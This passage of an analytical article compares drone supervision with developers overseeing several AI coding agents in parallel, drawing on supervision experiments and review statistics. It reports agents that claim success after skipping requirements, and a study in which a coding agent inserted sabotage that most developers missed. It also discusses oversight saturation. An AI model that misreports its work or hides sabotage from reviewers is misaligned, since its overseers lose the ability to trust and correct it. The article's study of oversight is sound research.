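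A single fan-out figure means little when turns differ this much. If a developer needs 30 seconds to handle the result of a 45-second turn, the activity-time equation gives 1.5 agents, but if she needs five minutes after a 45-minute turn, it gives nine. Anthropic didn't measure these interaction times, so both figures are only illustrations.

As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 percent of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift towards active monitoring, which is plausible, but the data don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed.

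Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. Better agents, clearer instructions or less careful watching could each reduce interventions. Less careful watching is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because success rose.

### An experiment with a supervision display

Long and colleagues also ran the closest equivalent to a drone experiment. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, worked on two small software projects for up to 20 minutes each. Each project had six tasks, including two that changed the same file and two that had to be done in order. Each developer completed one project with ParallelPilot and the other with the ordinary coding agent.

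ParallelPilot suggests which tasks can run together and shows each agent's status on a dashboard. An agent's card turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs an answer, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
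| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The last three rows are participants' own ratings. The differences in the first four rows were statistically significant, but those in the last two were not. Participants noticed more often that an agent needed them but were not clearly better at correcting it. One participant reported being less likely to inspect the work deeply, and others said that checking each session by hand had helped them remember what the agents were doing.

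Output per minute rose by 63 percent while the peak number of agents rose by 41 percent, so extra agents alone probably don't explain the gain. Better planning may have helped too, but the experiment tested the planner, the session records and the dashboard together, so it can't separate their effects.

The experiment also left out the most important part of interaction time, which is reviewing code and merging the agents' changes. The researchers checked that reported completions matched changes in the code, but they did not look for defects. The results show that people with better information can keep more agents working, at least for 20 minutes, but they don't show whether people can also make sure that more agents' work is correct.

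### When longer runs don't raise fan-out

Agents that work longer without help seem to need less supervision, but they may also produce more for a person to check. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes, after which the developer spends four minutes checking the result and one minute writing the next instruction. A newer agent works for 80 minutes on a task four times as large. All the numbers are invented, and fan-out is the run divided by the interaction time, plus one:

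| Case | Run | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20 min | 5 min | 5 |
| Newer agent, same time to check and instruct | 80 min | 5 min | 17 |
| Newer agent, four times as much to check and instruct | 80 min | 20 min | 5 |
| Newer agent, large changes also harder to check | 80 min | 32 min | 3.5 |

In the third row, the run is four times as long but fan-out is still five. If the instruction still takes one minute, fan-out rises to only 5.7. The developer gets a large gain only if she can check the longer run with much less effort per line.

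Developers have described this limit from experience. The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend* quotes Simon Willison, a software engineer, who was at first sceptical of running several agents because his reviewing speed was the natural bottleneck. Osmani, in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, compares the developer to the one part of a computer program that can't run in parallel. In the third row, 20 of every 100 minutes of work have to pass through the developer, so she can get work done at most five times as fast, however many agents she runs.

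The limit could be much lower for someone who reads all the code. Long and colleagues quote estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute and that a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, one minute of continuous writing would take 3.5 to 10 minutes to read, which gives a fan-out below 1.3. That figure is too low for a whole session, because agents spend some of their time searching and testing. But people who run three or more agents probably aren't reading every line as they go.

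Automatic tests and selective review can raise the limit by reducing how much a person has to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. If those shares applied to the 16 minutes of checking in the third row, fan-out would be about 8.8 and 10.2. At 76 percent reliability, though, about a quarter of the results would still be wrong, which many projects couldn't accept.

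### What happened to review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best large-scale evidence on review. The study followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer.

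The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to about 245. A typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers therefore seem to have handled the extra work mainly by commenting on a smaller share of pull requests, although some may have read the code carefully before approving it without comment.

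Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the final decision, after the researchers adjusted for size, author and month. This is elapsed time, which includes periods when nobody was looking at the code, so it can't replace a measurement of interaction time.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, and neither did the share that developers followed with quick bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and problems that appear later. The study shows that output grew faster than human review, but not how many more errors got through.

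It also doesn't measure how many agents a developer can supervise. He and colleagues didn't report how many agents anyone ran at once, how often developers stepped in or how carefully they checked the work before submitting it. The developers' colleagues also did part of the checking. A developer might seem able to run six agents because two other people review the agents' work, so a fair estimate has to include the reviewers' time.

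### Errors that look like success

An operator can see from the map that something is wrong when a drone circles a finished target, but an AI agent may make a mistake and report that everything went well. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collects users' accounts of such failures. In one, the agent never built pagination, ignored an option named in the instructions and let invalid entries through. The user discovered this only by running further tests.

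People can miss even serious problems. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had put into their code. When a monitor gave explicit warnings, 56 percent still accepted the malicious code, so a warning on the screen doesn't guarantee a proper check. These figures aren't estimates of everyday error rates, because honest mistakes don't come with a cover story and may be easier to find.

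The danger grows when agents produce more than people can review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and says it can last a long time before anything visibly fails. People may start approving requests by reflex while the status display shows no delays. A drone operator can also approve by reflex, but a bad route often causes visible trouble within minutes.

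Standard measures of agents can make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agent developers largely judge success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight separately. By those measures, an agent that completes a long task without stopping looks better than one that pauses to show its work, even if a person can check the second agent's work faster.

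### Agents that share files and assumptions

The simple fan-out equation assumes that vehicles work independently, but agents on the same project often don't. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, two tasks conflict if one changes a file that the other reads or changes. Tasks that pass this test can still interfere through a shared assumption. For example, one agent might start storing times in seconds while another still expects minutes.

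Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, 11 of whom divided the code or tasks to keep agents from interfering with each other. One developer found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of agents. Three agents form three pairs, and six form 15. If the developer spent two minutes checking each pair, the total would rise from six minutes to 30. Separating the tasks well removes most of this work, but the average interaction time from three independent tasks would be a poor estimate for six connected ones.

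The number of agents can be unclear because one agent may start others. Jellyfish Research couldn't see these extra agents in its data. A developer who gives one order to an agent with ten helpers is more like a swarm commander than someone supervising eleven separate drones. In that case, researchers should report both the number of agents and the number of tasks she has to follow and check.

### Which drone findings are likely to carry over

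Queues should form with agents much as they do with drones. A long review can delay the answer to a simple question, so priority rules may matter as much for agents as for mixed drone teams.

People supervising agents, like drone operators, can also lose track of what is happening. Developers told Long and colleagues that they sometimes found an agent stuck on a question nobody had answered. A dashboard is a sensible remedy, as alerts are for drones. Alerts can also become a nuisance. *Babysitting AI Agents* describes an agent that kept presenting new versions of a plan instead of starting work. Unnecessary interruptions may make supervisors trust later requests less, as false alarms did in drone experiments, but someone needs to test this with agents.

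Attention may also drift during long runs, as it did in Hart's four-hour missions. Some of the developers Park and colleagues studied deliberately turned to other work while an agent ran. This may do no harm if the developer checks the result properly afterwards, but an agent that can send messages or change a live service may do damage before any review. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that more autonomy can shorten the time to intervene while one person supervises more systems.

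The numerical limits shouldn't be applied to supervising agents, since each describes one particular task. The ceiling of 70 percent busy time is also doubtful for agents, because much of the work is reading and checking, and a log that counts only typing would show a developer as idle while she reviews code.

New experiments have to measure how long review takes for each kind of task, how many defects people miss, and how both change with the number of agents. They should also last longer than one session, because a developer who accepts code for weeks without reading it may lose the knowledge she needs to correct the next mistake, and a 20-minute study can't detect that loss.

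### Turning a drone testbed into an agent testbed

A testbed for people who supervise AI agents can keep the scripted events, the secondary task and the common clock. It needs a different payload task, in which participants check each result against written requirements and combine the accepted changes into one working program.

Researchers first have to choose between live and recorded agents. A live agent can respond to any instruction, but two participants who give the same instruction may get different code. A recording gives everyone the same events but can't respond to an unexpected request. One compromise is to use live agents for conversation and insert prepared pieces of finished work at fixed points. Researchers should also use the same version of the agent throughout the study, so that they don't mistake the effect of an update for an effect of the display.

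The script should include failures with clear signs and failures without any:

- An agent stops and asks which of two approaches to take. According to Anthropic, this was the most common reason Claude Code stopped, at 35 percent.
- An agent keeps running but makes no progress.
- An agent reports success after leaving out one requirement.
- Two agents each produce working code, but the combined program fails.
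- An agent asks for help it doesn't need.

For each hidden defect, the researchers need to record when it entered the code, when another agent first used the faulty part, when the participant opened it and when she recognised the problem. They should also record who sent each message, so that they don't have to infer it from the transcript. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates working time from messages that people typed, and cautions that messages from an agent that starts other agents can look the same, although a spot check of 100 messages found no obvious mistakes.

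To estimate fan-out, researchers can vary the number of agents and the total amount of work as they would with drones, for example by giving each participant one, two, four and eight agents. The main score should be the number of tasks that pass a hidden set of tests after the participant has accepted and combined them, with a separate count of accepted defects. Suppose a participant accepts ten tasks from four agents, including one defective task, and 14 from eight agents, including six defective tasks. The larger team has produced only eight good tasks, compared with nine from the smaller team, and someone still has to find the six defective ones.
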